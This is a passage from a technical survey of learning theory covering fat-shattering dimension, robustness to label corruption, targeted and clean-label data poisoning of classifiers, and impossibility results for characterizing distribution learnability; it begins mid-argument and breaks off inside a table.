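The same condition determines whether a class can be learned agnostically. Agnostic learning requires at most on the order of (d · log²(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε² examples, where d is the dimension at scale ε/9, by a bound of Bartlett and Long quoted in *From learnable objects to learnable random objects* (Anderson and Benedikt, 2025). For nondecreasing functions and ε = 0.1, d is 45. Finite dimension at every scale gives uniform convergence, as finite VC dimension does for yes/no classes.

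The reduction by Hopkins and colleagues does not apply to the f_i, because it needs a coarsened version of the class to be learnable.

### A shorter code, and what averaging does to it

Anderson and Benedikt use a class with a more economical code. They split the inputs into blocks X₀, X₁, X₂ and so on. Each function h_b corresponds to a sequence b of zeros and ones with only finitely many ones, and its value on block X_j is

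h_b(x) = ¾ · b_j + ⅛ · (b₀ + b₁/2 + b₂/4 + …)

For b = 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, … the second term is ⅛ × 1.375 = 0.171875. The function equals 0.921875 on X₀ and 0.171875 on X₁. A learner that sees 0.171875 multiplies it by 8, writes the result, 1.375, in binary as 1.011, and reads off the sequence 1, 0, 1, 1. Because b can contain only finitely many ones, each number has only one allowed binary expansion.

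This class slightly changes the one in Attias and colleagues, which has a separate family of functions for every number d of blocks. Functions from families with different d can agree at one input and differ at another, and using a single infinite list of blocks avoids this. The fat-shattering dimension is infinite in both versions.

Anderson and Benedikt asked whether a class stays learnable when one adds averages of its functions. It does in the agnostic case, but not always in the realizable case. Their counterexample is the class of the h_b, for which averages of two functions cannot be learned even from exact labels. Their proof uses the graph dimension, which, by the theorem of Attias and colleagues, determines only whether every method that fits the sample exactly will succeed. The proof therefore leaves open whether another learner could succeed, but a direct argument shows that none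 can.

Let d_j = b_j + c_j, which is 0, 1 or 2. The plain average of h_b and h_c equals ⅜ · d_j on block X_j, plus a hidden term 1/16 · (d₀ + d₁/2 + d₂/4 + …) that is the same on all blocks. For two neighbouring digits, the pairs 1, 0 and 0, 2 add the same amount to the hidden term, because each digit has half the weight of the one before. One can therefore choose either pair for blocks 0 and 1, again for blocks 2 and 3, and so on, without changing the hidden term. The labels on the even-numbered blocks can then follow any pattern of C and C + ⅜, with the same C throughout. Exact labels on a sample of these blocks give no information about the others, and the expected error is at least 3/32.

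Anderson and Benedikt also describe when the gap between exact and inexact labels disappears. Suppose that applying a continuous map to all the values of any class in a family always gives another class in the family. If every class in the family is learnable from exact labels, then every class is learnable in the agnostic case. To prove this, suppose one class has infinite fat-shattering dimension. Then there are two levels r < s such that, on arbitrarily large sets of points, its functions produce every pattern of "at most r" and "at least s". A continuous map that sends everything up to r to 0 and everything from s upwards to 1 turns these patterns into exact zeros and ones and erases the fine digits. The resulting class is unlearnable even from exact labels. Anderson and Benedikt state the condition for one-to-one maps, but it has to include maps that flatten part of the range, as this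 one does, because a one-to-one map would preserve the code in the fine digits.

### What decides learnability from exact labels

Finite fat-shattering dimension is sufficient but not necessary for realizable regression, as the functions f_i show. Simon proved in 1997 that a class is unlearnable if, for some fixed gap, there are arbitrarily large sets of points where each point has two values at least that far apart and functions in the class take exactly those values in every combination. In 2023, Attias and colleagues found the first condition that is both necessary and sufficient.

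Their condition concerns a game in which the learner knows the labels of all but one of n points and has to predict the missing label. The labellings from the class that agree on all the other points form a group, and a prediction rule picks one labelling from each group. For a given true labelling, the rule errs at a point if its prediction would be off by more than γ when that point's label is missing. The one-inclusion graph dimension at scale γ is the largest n for which there are n points, and finitely many labellings of them, such that every rule errs on more than n/3 of the points when some labelling in this finite set is the true one. A class is learnable from exact labels if and only if this dimension is finite for every γ.

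No two of the functions f_i agree at any input, so on two or more points each group contains a single labelling and the rule never errs. The dimension is therefore at most 1. After rounding, the class can give n points all 2ⁿ combinations of 0 and ¾. Each group then contains two labellings, and the rule is wrong for one of them. There are n · 2ⁿ⁻¹ groups, so the rule makes n/2 errors per labelling on average, and more than n/3 on some labelling. This holds for every n, so the dimension is infinite.

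If the dimension is finite, some rule, given enough examples, is off by more than γ on at most a third of new inputs. Attias and colleagues train several such rules on reweighted versions of the sample and predict with a weighted median of their outputs, which is accurate on the whole sample. The combined rule can be reconstructed from a small part of the sample, so it is also accurate on new inputs.

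Attias and colleagues showed that uniform convergence, success of every method that fits the sample, and learnability coincide in yes/no classification but are three different properties in realizable regression. They also proposed a dimension that may be easier to compute, a scaled form of one that determines learnability in classification with many labels. They proved that this dimension is finite for every learnable class and conjectured that every class for which it is finite is learnable.

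Each of these dimensions has a separate value for every γ. Lechner and Ben-David (2024) proved in *Inherent limitations of dimensions for characterizing learnability of distribution classes* that no single number characterizes the learnability of real-valued functions as the VC dimension does for two-valued functions, whether or not the labels are exact. This is because the required sample size can grow arbitrarily fast as ε shrinks. For example, suppose a class has a separate set of n_k points for each k and contains every function that equals 1/k on some points of that set and 0 everywhere else. For these functions, always predicting 0 gives error at most 1/k, but getting error well below 1/k takes on the order of n_k examples, and n_k can grow arbitrarily fast with k.

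### Small changes to all labels, large changes to a few

Rounding affects every example. If an adversary instead corrupts fewer than half of the examples, the f_i can still be learned, however the adversary changes those examples. The learner decodes an index from each label, ignores labels that don't decode, and outputs the function whose index appears most often. Every clean example gives the true i, so i has a majority and the error is zero.

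If each example is corrupt with probability η < ½, as under malicious noise, the probability that at least half of m examples are corrupt is at most e^(−2m(½ − η)²), by Hoeffding's inequality. With η = 0.1, 20 examples keep this probability below 0.2%. With η = 0.4, 150 examples keep it below 5%. The proof of the error floor for yes/no classes under malicious noise needs two functions that agree on some input, and no two of the f_i do, so the floor does not apply here.

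| Corruption of the data | Effect on learning the f_i |
|---|---|
| Round every label, moving each by at most 6 × 10⁻¹¹ | Expected error at least 0.1875 at any sample size |
| Add random noise to every label | Not learnable |
| Replace a random 10% of examples with anything | Zero error from 20 examples, with probability above 99.8% |
| Delete 10% of the examples | Zero error from any one that remains |

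Total variation distance explains the difference. Replacing 10% of the examples changes the distribution of pairs (x, f(x)) by at most 0.1. Rounding every label changes it by 1, the maximum, because no f_i takes the value 0 or ¾. The class is robustly learnable with α = 2 under contamination in total variation, because the error is zero when η is below ½ and the bound 2η is at least 1 otherwise.

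The vote works because every example contains the whole code. An adversary who can corrupt a small share of the examples could defeat the learner only if few examples contained the code, as in the distribution classes of 2023, where a single rare outcome identifies the source.

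## 2021 to 2026: poisoning aimed at a single test point

So far, every adversary against yes/no classes has corrupted the sample once, and the learner's error has been averaged over all future inputs. But some attackers care about only one input, such as a loan applicant who can tamper with a bank's training data and wants the classifier to approve one application. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to introduce instance-targeted poisoning, in which the adversary knows the test input before corrupting the data. Some versions of this attack make a learnable yes/no class unlearnable.

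In this attack, n training examples and one test example (x, y) are drawn from the same distribution. The adversary sees all of them and replaces up to ηn of the training examples with arbitrary examples. The learner receives the altered sample, but not x, and outputs a rule. The learner's error is the probability, over the draw of the sample and the test example, that some allowed alteration makes the rule wrong at x.

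The adversary has the same power over the sample as under nasty noise, but it can choose a different corrupted sample for each test input x instead of one for all of them. Every input that some alteration could make the learner misclassify therefore counts toward the error.

### When the adversary may replace a share η of the examples

Suppose a class can label 100 points in every possible way, and the adversary can replace a fraction η = 0.01 of the examples. Of these points, 99 have probability 0.0099 each and the last has the remaining 0.0199. A separate fair coin flip sets each point's label. If the test input x is one of the 99, then in a large sample about 0.99% of the examples are copies of x, which is within the adversary's budget. The adversary replaces them all with copies of the last point, so the learner has no information about the label of x and is wrong half the time. Since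 x is one of the 99 points with probability 0.98, the expected error is about 0.49, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. Under nasty noise at the same contamination level, choosing the function with the fewest mistakes on the sample guarantees an error of about 0.02.

In general, this argument gives a lower bound of about dη/2 on the error for a class of VC dimension d, as long as dη is at most 1. Hanneke and colleagues use a variant with probability η/2 on each point, which works for every sample size of at least 1/η. They prove a lower bound of order dη for every class with two functions that agree on some input and disagree on another, so the error is at least of order η even when the VC dimension is 1.

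Hanneke and colleagues also found a learner that matches this bound up to a constant factor when the clean data come from a member of the class. It splits the sample into about 7ηn blocks, trains a classifier on each using the one-inclusion graph algorithm of Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth, and outputs the majority vote. The one-inclusion graph algorithm treats the test input's label as the missing one in the game described for realizable regression. Suppose a block has m clean training examples, which makes m + 1 points with the test point. With yes/no labels, some prediction rule errs on at most d of these points when each point's label is hidden in turn, whichever labelling is true. Each point is equally likely to be the test point, so the expected error is at most d/(m + 1).

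Let η = 0.001, n = 100,000 and d = 2, as for the class of intervals on a line. There are 700 blocks of about 143 examples, and each block's classifier has an expected error of about 1.4%. The adversary can change 100 examples, which affects at most 100 blocks. The majority can therefore be wrong at x only if at least 250 classifiers are wrong there before any examples are changed. On average about 10 of the 700 are, so by Markov's inequality the probability that at least 250 are wrong is at most 4%. The same calculation for any d and η gives an error of at most about 20dη.

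The vote also provides a certificate for each prediction. If the blocks vote 650 to 50, the adversary would have to change at least 300 examples to alter the outcome. The certificate guarantees that the prediction is stable, though it may still be wrong.

For d = 100 and η = 0.01, the bound 20dη equals 20, which is uninformative because the error can't exceed 1. Each block would have only about 14 examples, far too few for a class of VC dimension 100. For the same class, the bound falls to 0.2 at η = 0.0001 and 0.02 at η = 0.00001. So each class of finite VC dimension is still robustly learnable, with a constant α of about 20d. But no single α works for all these classes, whereas α = 2 does when the adversary doesn't know the test point.

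### When no function in the class is perfect

The damage is greater in the agnostic case, where it matters whether the learner may use randomness. Suppose there is a single input, the two functions are "always yes" and "always no", and the labels are fair coin flips, so both functions have error ½. A learner sees a million labels and outputs the more common one. The number of yes labels has a standard deviation of 500, so an adversary that may change 1,500 labels, or 0.15% of the sample, can almost always make either label the more common one. The adversary has seen the test label, so it makes the opposite label more common, and the learner's error is about 99.9%.

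Hanneke and colleagues proved that every deterministic learner has a weak point of this kind. As the share of yes labels in the source rises from 0 to 1, the learner's probability of answering yes also goes from 0 to 1, unless the learner ignores even unanimous data, so for some source that probability is ½. At that source, an adversary can nearly always force either answer by changing somewhat more than √n labels. Their best guarantee for a deterministic learner was an error of at most a constant multiple of the error of the best function in the class, plus a term of order dη.

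A randomized learner can avoid the sudden switch. Suppose its probability of answering yes rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as the share of yes labels goes from 48% to 52%. With η = 0.0002, the adversary can move this probability by only 0.005, which raises the error by at most half a percentage point. Hedging also adds up to half a percentage point of error without an adversary. For example, if the true share is 51%, the learner answers yes three quarters of the time and has an error of 49.5%, while always answering yes would give 49%. The total excess is therefore at most one percentage point. A steeper line reduces the error from hedging but gives the adversary more influence, and the best compromise has an excess error of order √η.

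Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues proved in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) that no learner can do better than this order. A learner that does well on clean data must go from almost always answering no to almost always answering yes as the share of yes labels rises across a range of width about 2√η around ½. That range contains about 1/√η steps of width 2η, so on at least one of them the probability of answering yes rises by an amount of order √η. The adversary picks a source whose share of yes labels is in the middle of that step. After seeing the test label, it moves the share up or down to make the wrong answer more likely.

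For a class of VC dimension d, the optimal excess error is of order √(dη), up to logarithmic factors. The lower bound uses d such coins, one for each of d points that the class can label in every way. Only about n/d of the n examples concern any one coin, so an adversary that corrupts only the test coin's examples can corrupt a share dη of them. The adversary draws the coins' biases independently at random, so the learner can't infer one from the others. The learner that achieves the rate picks a function from the class at random, with a probability that shrinks exponentially with the number of mistakes the function makes on the sample. Its guarantee holds even if the adversary sees the learner's random bits, because the source is fixed before the learner draws them.

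For d = 1, reducing η by a factor of 100 reduces the excess error by a factor of only about 10. So no constant α bounds the excess error by αη, even for a class of two functions.

### Unlimited additions with correct labels

*Robust learning under clean-label attack* (Blum, Hanneke and colleagues, 2021) studies an attacker that can add any number of correctly labeled examples to the training set but cannot change or remove the original ones. The attacker knows the training set, the true function and the test input. The paper defines the attackable rate as the probability that the test input is one the attacker can make the learner misclassify. It calls a class robustly learnable if the attackable rate can be made as small as desired with enough clean examples.

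Whether correctly labelled additions do harm can depend on the learner. Suppose the true label is no everywhere between 0 and 1, and the learner knows only that the yes region is a possibly empty interval. One learner outputs the longest interval that contains no example labelled no. Its average error is small, but for any x outside the sample, an attacker can fill the other gaps with correctly labelled points until the gap around x is the longest. If no single input has positive probability, the attackable rate is therefore 1. A second learner outputs the shortest interval that contains all the examples labelled yes. That interval never extends beyond the true one, and correctly labelled additions can only bring it closer to the truth, so they don't help an attacker.

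The same idea works for every class that is closed under intersection, such as axis-parallel rectangles. In such a class, the region where two functions both answer yes is itself the yes region of some function in the class. The learner answers yes only where every function consistent with the data answers yes. By a bound of Hanneke's, (21d + 16 ln(3/δ))/ε clean examples are enough, or about 1,080 for intervals with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. Classes of VC dimension 1 are safe too, but they need a different learner, whose errors also can only shrink as correct examples are added.

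A linear classifier labels points as positive on one side of a straight line, a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent. These classifiers can be learned from clean data because their VC dimension in n dimensions is n + 1. But Blum and colleagues proved that in two or more dimensions, no learner can make the attackable rate small at every source, however large the clean sample is.

The attack in three dimensions is easy to picture in the plane, because the rule "yes inside this circle" is a linear classifier in the three numbers a, b and a² + b², where a and b are a point's coordinates.

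1. Let the true rule be "yes" on a disc, including its rim. All the data come from the rim, so every label is yes.
2. The test input x is also on the rim. The attacker draws a second circle of the same size that touches the first from outside at x.
3. The attacker adds as many random points from the second circle as there are clean examples. They lie outside the disc, so their correct label is no.

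The learner now sees one circle of yes points and one circle of no points that touch at x. Two rules fit all of these points. One is the true rule, and the other answers no on the second disc, including its rim, and yes everywhere else. The rules give different answers at x. If the second rule had been the true one, with all the data on the second circle, the attacker would have added yes points from the first circle, and the learner would have seen the same data. When both kinds of rule are equally likely and the position of the circle is random, every learner is wrong at x half the time. More data does not help, since the attacker can match any sample size.

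Blum and colleagues place the circles on a sphere, where they can choose one uniformly at random. Their proof for straight lines in the plane uses a separate construction.

For any one corrupted sample, the learner can be right everywhere on the true circle except at the point of contact, which has probability zero, so its average error can remain tiny. But the attacker can put the point of contact at any test input, so the attackable rate is ½.

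The attack depends on data that lie exactly on the boundary. If there is a gap, or margin, between the data and the boundary, linear classifiers become robustly learnable. One learner divides the space into cells narrower than this gap and gives each cell the label of any example in it. No cell that contains data can cross the boundary, so all correctly labelled examples in a cell, including the attacker's, have the same label. The learner needs examples from nearly all the cells where data are likely to fall, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the dimension. In ten dimensions, halving the gap multiplies the number of cells by about 1,000.

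Blum and colleagues proved that the number of examples needed must grow exponentially with the dimension. In the plane, however, they found a learner that uses binary search to find the boundary's direction, and its sample size grows only slightly faster than log(1/γ) for margin γ. Reducing γ from 0.01 to 0.0001 increases the sample size by less than two thirds. The bound still goes to infinity as γ goes to zero.

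Support vector machines, which choose the boundary farthest from the examples, are vulnerable even to a single added point. Blum and colleagues describe a source with margin ⅛ on which these machines need a number of examples exponential in the dimension to withstand such an attack. Most of the data sit at one point labelled no, and the rest are spread over a half-sphere labelled yes. In high dimensions, a new input on the half-sphere is far from all the yes examples. The attacker adds a point just across the boundary from the input, correctly labelled no. Because this point is closer to the input than the yes examples are, the machine wrongly labels the input no.

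If the adversary can add at most t points, every class of finite VC dimension d is robustly learnable again. A learner that splits the data into 10t + 1 blocks and takes a vote needs on the order of dt/ε examples to reach error ε, up to logarithmic factors, and for some classes every learner needs at least that order. If the added points are a share η of the sample, the error is about dη, the same order as when the adversary replaces points.

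### Correct additions without a target

In the circle attack, the attacker knows the test point x. *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions* (Larsen, Pabbaraju and Shetty, 2026) studies an attacker that does not. This monotone adversary sees n clean examples and adds any number of correctly labelled ones. The learner gets all the examples in random order, and its error is averaged over fresh inputs from the clean source.

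Classes of finite VC dimension d remain learnable. Any function in the class that fits all the data also fits the n clean points, which are an ordinary independent sample. Its expected error is therefore at most of order (d/n) · log(n/d), however many points the adversary adds. Without an adversary, the best learners achieve order d/n, so the adversary can increase the best achievable error by at most a logarithmic factor.

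Larsen and colleagues showed that the known optimal learners lose their advantage. The one-inclusion graph algorithm relies on each point being equally likely to be the test point. An adversary that adds points after seeing the sample breaks this symmetry, and with n added points it can force an expected error of ¼ on a class of VC dimension 1. If the adversary must choose its points before the sample is drawn, the algorithm keeps its error of at most d/(n + 1).

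Other optimal learners take a majority vote among functions that each fit part of the data. Suppose there are 190 equally likely inputs, the true function always answers no, and every other function in the class answers yes on exactly one of them. In a sample of 1,000, the probability that at least one input is missing is about 60%. The adversary then adds a few copies of an extra input that encodes the missing one. All functions in the class answer no on the extra input, so the copies rule nothing out. But for each part of the data that contains a copy, the learner may pick the function that answers yes on the missing input. If most parts contain a copy, the vote is wrong on the missing input, which has probability 1/190, or 0.53%, while d/n is 0.1%. Larsen and colleagues obtained the same logarithmic loss, on a slightly larger class, for a learner that picks a random fitting function for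 each part.

They could not determine whether some other learner avoids the loss. In August 2026, Mehrotra proved in *Optimal rates for learning with monotone adversaries* that no learner does in general, a result reported by Johny (2026) in *When Does More Correct Data Hurt?* The best error guarantee that holds for all classes of VC dimension d is of order (d/n) · log(en/d) for d ≥ 2 and 1/n for d = 1. Mehrotra's lower bound uses pairs of functions that disagree on an input of probability about log(n)/n, which has a fair chance of being missing from the sample. The adversary can then add correctly labelled points so that the final sample is the same whichever function is true, and the learner has to guess the label of the missing input.

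The logarithmic factor is a worst case that some classes avoid. Johny proved that a learner keeps its clean-data error against the monotone adversary if correct additions can only shrink the set of inputs on which it errs. Classes closed under intersection have such a learner, with error of order d/n. One example is the class of functions that label at most two inputs yes. The learner predicts yes only on inputs it has seen labelled yes, so each correct addition either reveals another such input or changes nothing. This class and Mehrotra's hard class both have VC dimension 2, but the hard class has error of order log(n)/n against the adversary, so the VC dimension does not determine how much correct additions increase the error.

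All of these guarantees rely on finite VC dimension. In classification with infinitely many labels, a class can be learnable without uniform convergence, so the argument that any function that fits the data well has low error no longer applies. Larsen and colleagues left open whether any learner's error goes to zero in this setting against a monotone adversary.

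## 2023: families with too many look-alike members, and how one rare point makes them learnable

Finite VC dimension kept yes/no classes learnable in most of these settings, but classes of distributions have no such guarantee. Some contain so many members with look-alike samples that every learner fails, even on clean data. If each member also has one rare outcome of its own, seeing that outcome once identifies the member, and the class becomes easy to learn from clean data. The separation between learning from clean data and learning from contaminated data combines these two facts.

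### Uniform distributions over unknown finite sets

In the class of uniform distributions over finite sets of whole numbers, each member has a finite set A and gives every number in A the probability 1/|A|. The learner knows the class but not A.

If no set had more than K elements, the class would still be infinite, but it would be learnable. The learner would output the uniform distribution over the numbers it had seen, which is exactly right once it has seen all of A. The probability that some element is still missing after m draws is at most K · e^(−m/K), so K · ln(K/δ) draws are enough to bring it down to δ. For K = 10 and δ = 0.05, that is 53 draws.

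Without a limit on the size of A, no number of draws is enough. Consider a learner that uses 100 draws, and compare two ways of producing its sample.

1. Draw 100 numbers uniformly from the set B of whole numbers from 1 to 100 million.
2. Choose a random subset A of B with one million elements, then draw 100 numbers uniformly from A.

The second sample contains 4,950 pairs of draws, and the two numbers in a pair are equal with probability one in a million, so the probability that any number repeats is at most 0.495%. In the first sample, this probability is about a hundred times smaller. If no number repeats, both samples are uniformly random sequences of 100 different numbers from B. This is true of the second sample because the random choice of A is symmetric across the elements of B. The distributions of the two samples therefore differ by at most 0.5% in total variation.

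The sources themselves are at distance 0.99, almost the largest possible, because a draw from A always lies in A, while a draw from B lies in A with probability 0.01.

The argument depends on A being random. If the learner only had to choose between B and one known set A, three draws would almost always be enough, since three draws from B all land in A with probability one in a million. But the number of possible choices of A has about 2.4 million digits, and after 100 draws the learner still can't rule out any set that contains the numbers it saw.

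A larger sample only requires larger sets. With 1,000 draws from a million elements, some number repeats with probability of about 39%, but with 100 million elements the probability is back to 0.5%. In general, a set of 100m² elements keeps the probability of a repeat at or below 0.5% for m draws, and B can again be a hundred times larger than A. The class contains sets of every size, so the comparison works for every m.

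### When samples look alike, every learner fails

Ben-David and Lechner published a lemma in 2025 that derives a lower bound on error from this kind of resemblance. Lechner and colleagues restate it and prove a version that allows for an adversary.

Let p be a distribution, and let Q be a rule for choosing a distribution q at random from a family. Suppose that every q in the family is more than γ away from p. Draw one sample of size m from p, and another by choosing q according to Q and then drawing m times from that q. Suppose that the distributions of these two samples differ by less than ζ in total variation. Then for every learner there is a source r, either p or a member of the family, such that, given m draws from r, the learner's output is more than γ/2 away from r with probability at least ½ − ζ/2.

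An output is "near p" if it is within γ/2 of p. The proof is based on how often the learner produces an output near p when p is the source.

- If this probability is at most ½ + ζ/2, the learner fails on p with probability at least ½ − ζ/2, and the proof is complete.
- If it is more than ½ + ζ/2, replace the sample from p by the two-stage sample. This changes the probability of any event by less than ζ, so the output is still near p with probability above ½ − ζ/2. That figure is an average over the choice of q, so it is at least that high for some particular q. Since p and q are more than γ apart, an output near p is more than γ/2 away from q. The learner therefore fails on this q.

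For the sets above, γ = 0.98 and ζ = 0.005 satisfy the conditions. Therefore, for every learner that uses 100 draws, the class has a member on which the learner's error is above 0.49 with probability at least 0.4975. The same bounds hold for every sample size, so the class is not learnable.

For uniform distributions, a direct count shows an even larger error. After the learner has seen its 100 draws, all million-element sets that contain those numbers are equally likely. Whatever distribution the learner outputs, on average at most 1% of its probability falls on the elements of A that it has not seen. The rest falls on numbers from the sample or outside A, which have a total probability of at most 0.01% under the true source. The average error is therefore almost 0.99. The lemma can't show an error above ½, because it compares the family with a single distribution p, but it depends only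 on the samples the learner receives, so it also applies after an adversary has changed them.

### A point that only one member can produce

The class can be made learnable by listing the finite sets of whole numbers as B₁, B₂, B₃ and so on, and adding a new kind of outcome called a tag. Member i of the new class produces tag i with probability 0.01, and otherwise a uniformly random number from B_i. For example, if the thirteenth set is {0, 2, 3}, member 13 produces 0, 2 and 3 with probability 0.33 each and tag 13 with probability 0.01.

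If the sample contains tag i, the learner outputs member i, with zero error. It fails only if none of the m draws is a tag, which has probability 0.99^m. With 299 draws this is just under 5%, whatever the accuracy ε and however large the set. The learner ignores the ordinary numbers, which are as uninformative as before.

In the regression example, every label identified the function f_i. Here, only about one draw in a hundred identifies the distribution.

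Tags work for any list of distributions. For example, the list can contain all distributions that give rational probabilities to finitely many whole numbers. The class of all distributions over the whole numbers is not learnable, and this list has members as close as desired to each of them. If each distribution on the list has its own tag with probability 0.01, 299 draws are again enough. Learnability from clean data therefore does not limit how complex distributions can be apart from their tags.

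The tagged class is also a counterexample to a conjecture, mentioned by Lechner and Ben-David, about which classes of distributions over discrete outcomes are learnable. For any two members p and q of a class, take the set of outcomes to which p gives at least as much probability as q. The conjecture is that the class is learnable exactly when the collection of all such sets has finite VC dimension. The tagged class is learnable, but its collection has infinite VC dimension. To see this, let T be any finite set of numbers and S any subset of T. Choose p so that p's own set contains the numbers in S and no others from T, and choose q so that q's own set contains all of T and is larger than p's. Then p gives more probability than q to every number in S and less to every other number in T. The collection can therefore pick out every subset of every finite set T.

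The less probable a tag is, the more draws the learner needs to find it. If every tag had probability one in a million, the learner would need about three million draws. Ben-David and colleagues used tags whose probabilities vary across the class to show that some classes can be learned from clean data but not from contaminated data.

### Why no single number characterizes learnable classes

In a 2016 survey, Diakonikolas listed as an open problem whether some measure determines how much data is needed to learn a class of distributions, as the VC dimension does, up to constant factors, for yes/no functions. Lechner and Ben-David (2023) answered in *Impossibility of Characterizing Distribution Learning* that no such measure exists.

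Lechner and Ben-David's classes use the look-alike family without identifying points. Let P(w, N) contain every distribution that produces 0 with probability 1 − w and otherwise a uniformly random number from some nonempty set A of numbers between 1 and N. A learner that always outputs "0 with certainty" has error at most w without any data. To do much better, a learner has to learn about A. They proved that for P(w, 4n), every learner needs at least n draws to get error at most w/8 with failure probability at most 1/7.

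Choose A at random among the sets with 2n elements, and give the learner n draws. Let C be the set of nonzero numbers in the sample, which has at most n elements. Given the sample, all sets of 2n elements that contain C are equally likely to be A. Choose a second such set, A′, at random among those that share only C with A. The pair is symmetric, so given the two sets, each is equally likely to be the true one. The corresponding distributions are at distance w(1 − |C|/2n), which is at least w/2, so any output is at least w/4 from one of them. The learner therefore has an error of at least w/4 with probability at least ½.

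When w = 0.08 and n = 1,000, a learner needs no data to reach error 0.08 but at least 1,000 draws to reach error 0.01. Increasing n raises the second requirement without limit and without changing the first.

Suppose that a dimension existed. It would assign each class a number d, finite exactly when the class is learnable, and some function f(d, ε, δ) would bound the sample size for every learnable class. For each k ≥ 8, let n_k be larger than f(d, 1/k, 1/7) for every d ≤ k. Let one class be the union of P(8/k, 4n_k) over all k ≥ 8.

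This class is learnable. For accuracy ε, all members with 8/k ≤ ε/4 are within ε/4 of the distribution that always produces 0, so the learner can replace them with that one distribution, which leaves a finite list. It then uses hypothesis selection, which picks a distribution from the list whose distance from the source is at most about 3 times that of the closest one. Because the class is learnable, it has some finite dimension d. But for any k ≥ max(8, d), reaching accuracy 1/k takes at least n_k draws, and n_k is larger than f(d, 1/k, 1/7), which contradicts the definition of f.

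The proof does not depend on how d is computed. Each value of d allows only one bound on how fast the sample size grows as ε shrinks, and d has only countably many values. For any countable list of such bounds, some learnable class has a sample size that grows faster than all of them.

### Finite evidence

A weaker goal than predicting sample sizes is a test that separates learnable classes from unlearnable ones. The VC dimension provides such a test. A class has dimension at least d if it contains 2^d functions that label some set of d points in every possible way, so finitely many functions are enough to prove this. The class is unlearnable if such functions exist for every d. Lechner and Ben-David define a general version of this test, which they call a finitary characterization. It is a list of statements such that a class is unlearnable exactly when it satisfies all of them. Whenever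 a class satisfies a statement, some finite part of the class is enough to prove it, and every class that contains this part also satisfies the statement.

They proved that distribution learning has no such list. For each k, let H_k contain all distributions that produce 0 with probability 1 − 1/k and otherwise a uniformly random number from a finite set of any size. H_k is unlearnable because it contains P(1/k, 4n) for every n, so no fixed number of draws is enough to reach accuracy 1/(8k). H_k therefore satisfies every statement on the supposed list. For each k, they took a finite part of H_k that proves the k-th statement, and they combined these parts into one class.

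The combined class satisfies every statement on the list, so it would be unlearnable if the list were correct. But the method above learns it. For accuracy 0.1, all members from the parts with k ≥ 40 are within 0.025 of the distribution that always produces 0. Only finitely many other members remain, so the learner can choose from a finite set of candidates. Therefore, no such list of statements can exist.

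This argument would fail for yes/no functions, because no class of them is, like H_k, easy to learn to accuracy 1/k but impossible to learn to accuracy 1/(8k). Lechner and Ben-David point out that all their impossibility results use sequences of classes like H_k, and that weak and full learnability coincide for most tasks with a known dimension.

For classes that can be learned with a number of samples at most polynomial in 1/ε and 1/δ, they ruled out only lists in which each statement has a fixed limit on the size of its evidence.

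### A separate dimension for each accuracy

The published version of the paper, from 2024, limits the conclusion to scale-invariant dimensions, which assign a class a single value for all accuracies. It leaves open the case of scale-sensitive dimensions, which can have a different value at each accuracy, as the fat-shattering dimension does for real-valued functions. Such a dimension could in principle be finite for H_k at accuracy 2/k, infinite for H_k at accuracy 1/(8k), and finite at every accuracy for the combined class.

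Lechner and Ben-David (2026) closed this gap in *No Scale Sensitive Dimension for Distribution Learning* by proving that no scale-sensitive combinatorial dimension characterizes the learnability of distribution classes either.

A result for a different problem illustrates how finite evidence can be insufficient at every accuracy. Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers*, study classification in which an input can have several correct labels but the training data show only one. In their example, each target function accepts exactly one of the labels 0 and 1 at each input. It also accepts all but finitely many of the labels 2, 3, 4 and so on, with the same exceptions at every input.

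The class of functions that accept the label 2 is easy to learn, since a learner that always answers 2 makes no mistakes. The class of all the functions is unlearnable, because the training data may show only zeros and ones, which give no information about unseen inputs, and the target may reject whichever of the other labels the learner is likely to guess. The best achievable error is ½, which the learner can get by guessing.

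Any finite collection of these functions rejects only finitely many labels in total, so all of them accept some common label, say 57. Swapping the names of labels 57 and 2 turns the collection into part of the easy class. Therefore, a dimension that depends only on finite parts of a class and ignores the names of labels has the same value for the easy class as for the unlearnable one, at every accuracy level. This construction drew on earlier work by Lechner and Ben-David.

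### No simple test for robustness

The scale-invariant results also apply to robust learnability. The classes H_k are unlearnable even from clean data, so no constant α makes them robustly learnable. The combined class is robustly learnable with α = 3, because selection from a finite list works for any source. The nearest distribution on the list is within opt + ε/4 of the source, and selection with a margin of ε/4 gives an error of at most 3 · opt + ε. So the argument that rules out a list of statements for learnability also rules out such a list for robust learnability. The argument about sample sizes also applies, because its class is robustly learnable with α = 3 for the same reason.

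Finite VC dimension guarantees that a class of yes/no functions is robustly learnable, but classes of distributions have to be studied one at a time. The lemma on look-alike samples can prove that a class is not robustly learnable if we find a family of members that an adversary can make indistinguishable. Failing to find such a family doesn't prove that the class is robustly learnable. Even a perfect test for clean learnability wouldn't tell us whether a class is robustly learnable, because the tagged class is learnable from clean data, but its learner relies entirely on outcomes that make up 1% of the data.

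## 2023: a class that clean data identify and a small removal makes unlearnable

In the tagged class, every tag has probability 0.01, so an adversary who removes 1% of the probability mass can delete the tag. That leaves a uniform distribution over an unknown finite set, which no learner can recover from any fixed number of draws. The class is still robustly learnable against removal, because the definition allows any constant α, and α = 200 is enough. If η is at least 0.005, the allowed error αη is at least 1, so every output meets it. If η is smaller, at least half of the tag's probability survives, and about 600 draws contain the tag with probability 95%. The learner then outputs the clean member, which is within η of the source.

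This loophole exists whenever all tags have the same probability. Closing it requires a class whose members have rarer and rarer tags, so that for every α some removal is small enough to break the bound. But if nothing else changes, no fixed number of clean draws is enough to find all the tags, and the class is unlearnable even from clean data. Ben-David and colleagues avoided this problem in 2023 with a class whose hard-to-learn part shrinks as the tags get rarer, but more slowly than the tags' probabilities do.

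### The class Q_g

The outcomes are pairs of whole numbers. List the nonempty finite sets of whole numbers as A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on. Choose an increasing function g with g(j) ≥ j that grows faster than linearly, so that g(j)/j eventually exceeds any constant. For all i and j from 1 upwards, the class Q_g has a member q_{i,j} with these probabilities:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| The common point (0, 0) | 1 − 1/j |
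| The pairs (a, 2j+1) with a in A_i, all equally likely | 1/j − 1/g(j) in total |
| The identifying point (i, 2j+2) | 1/g(j) |

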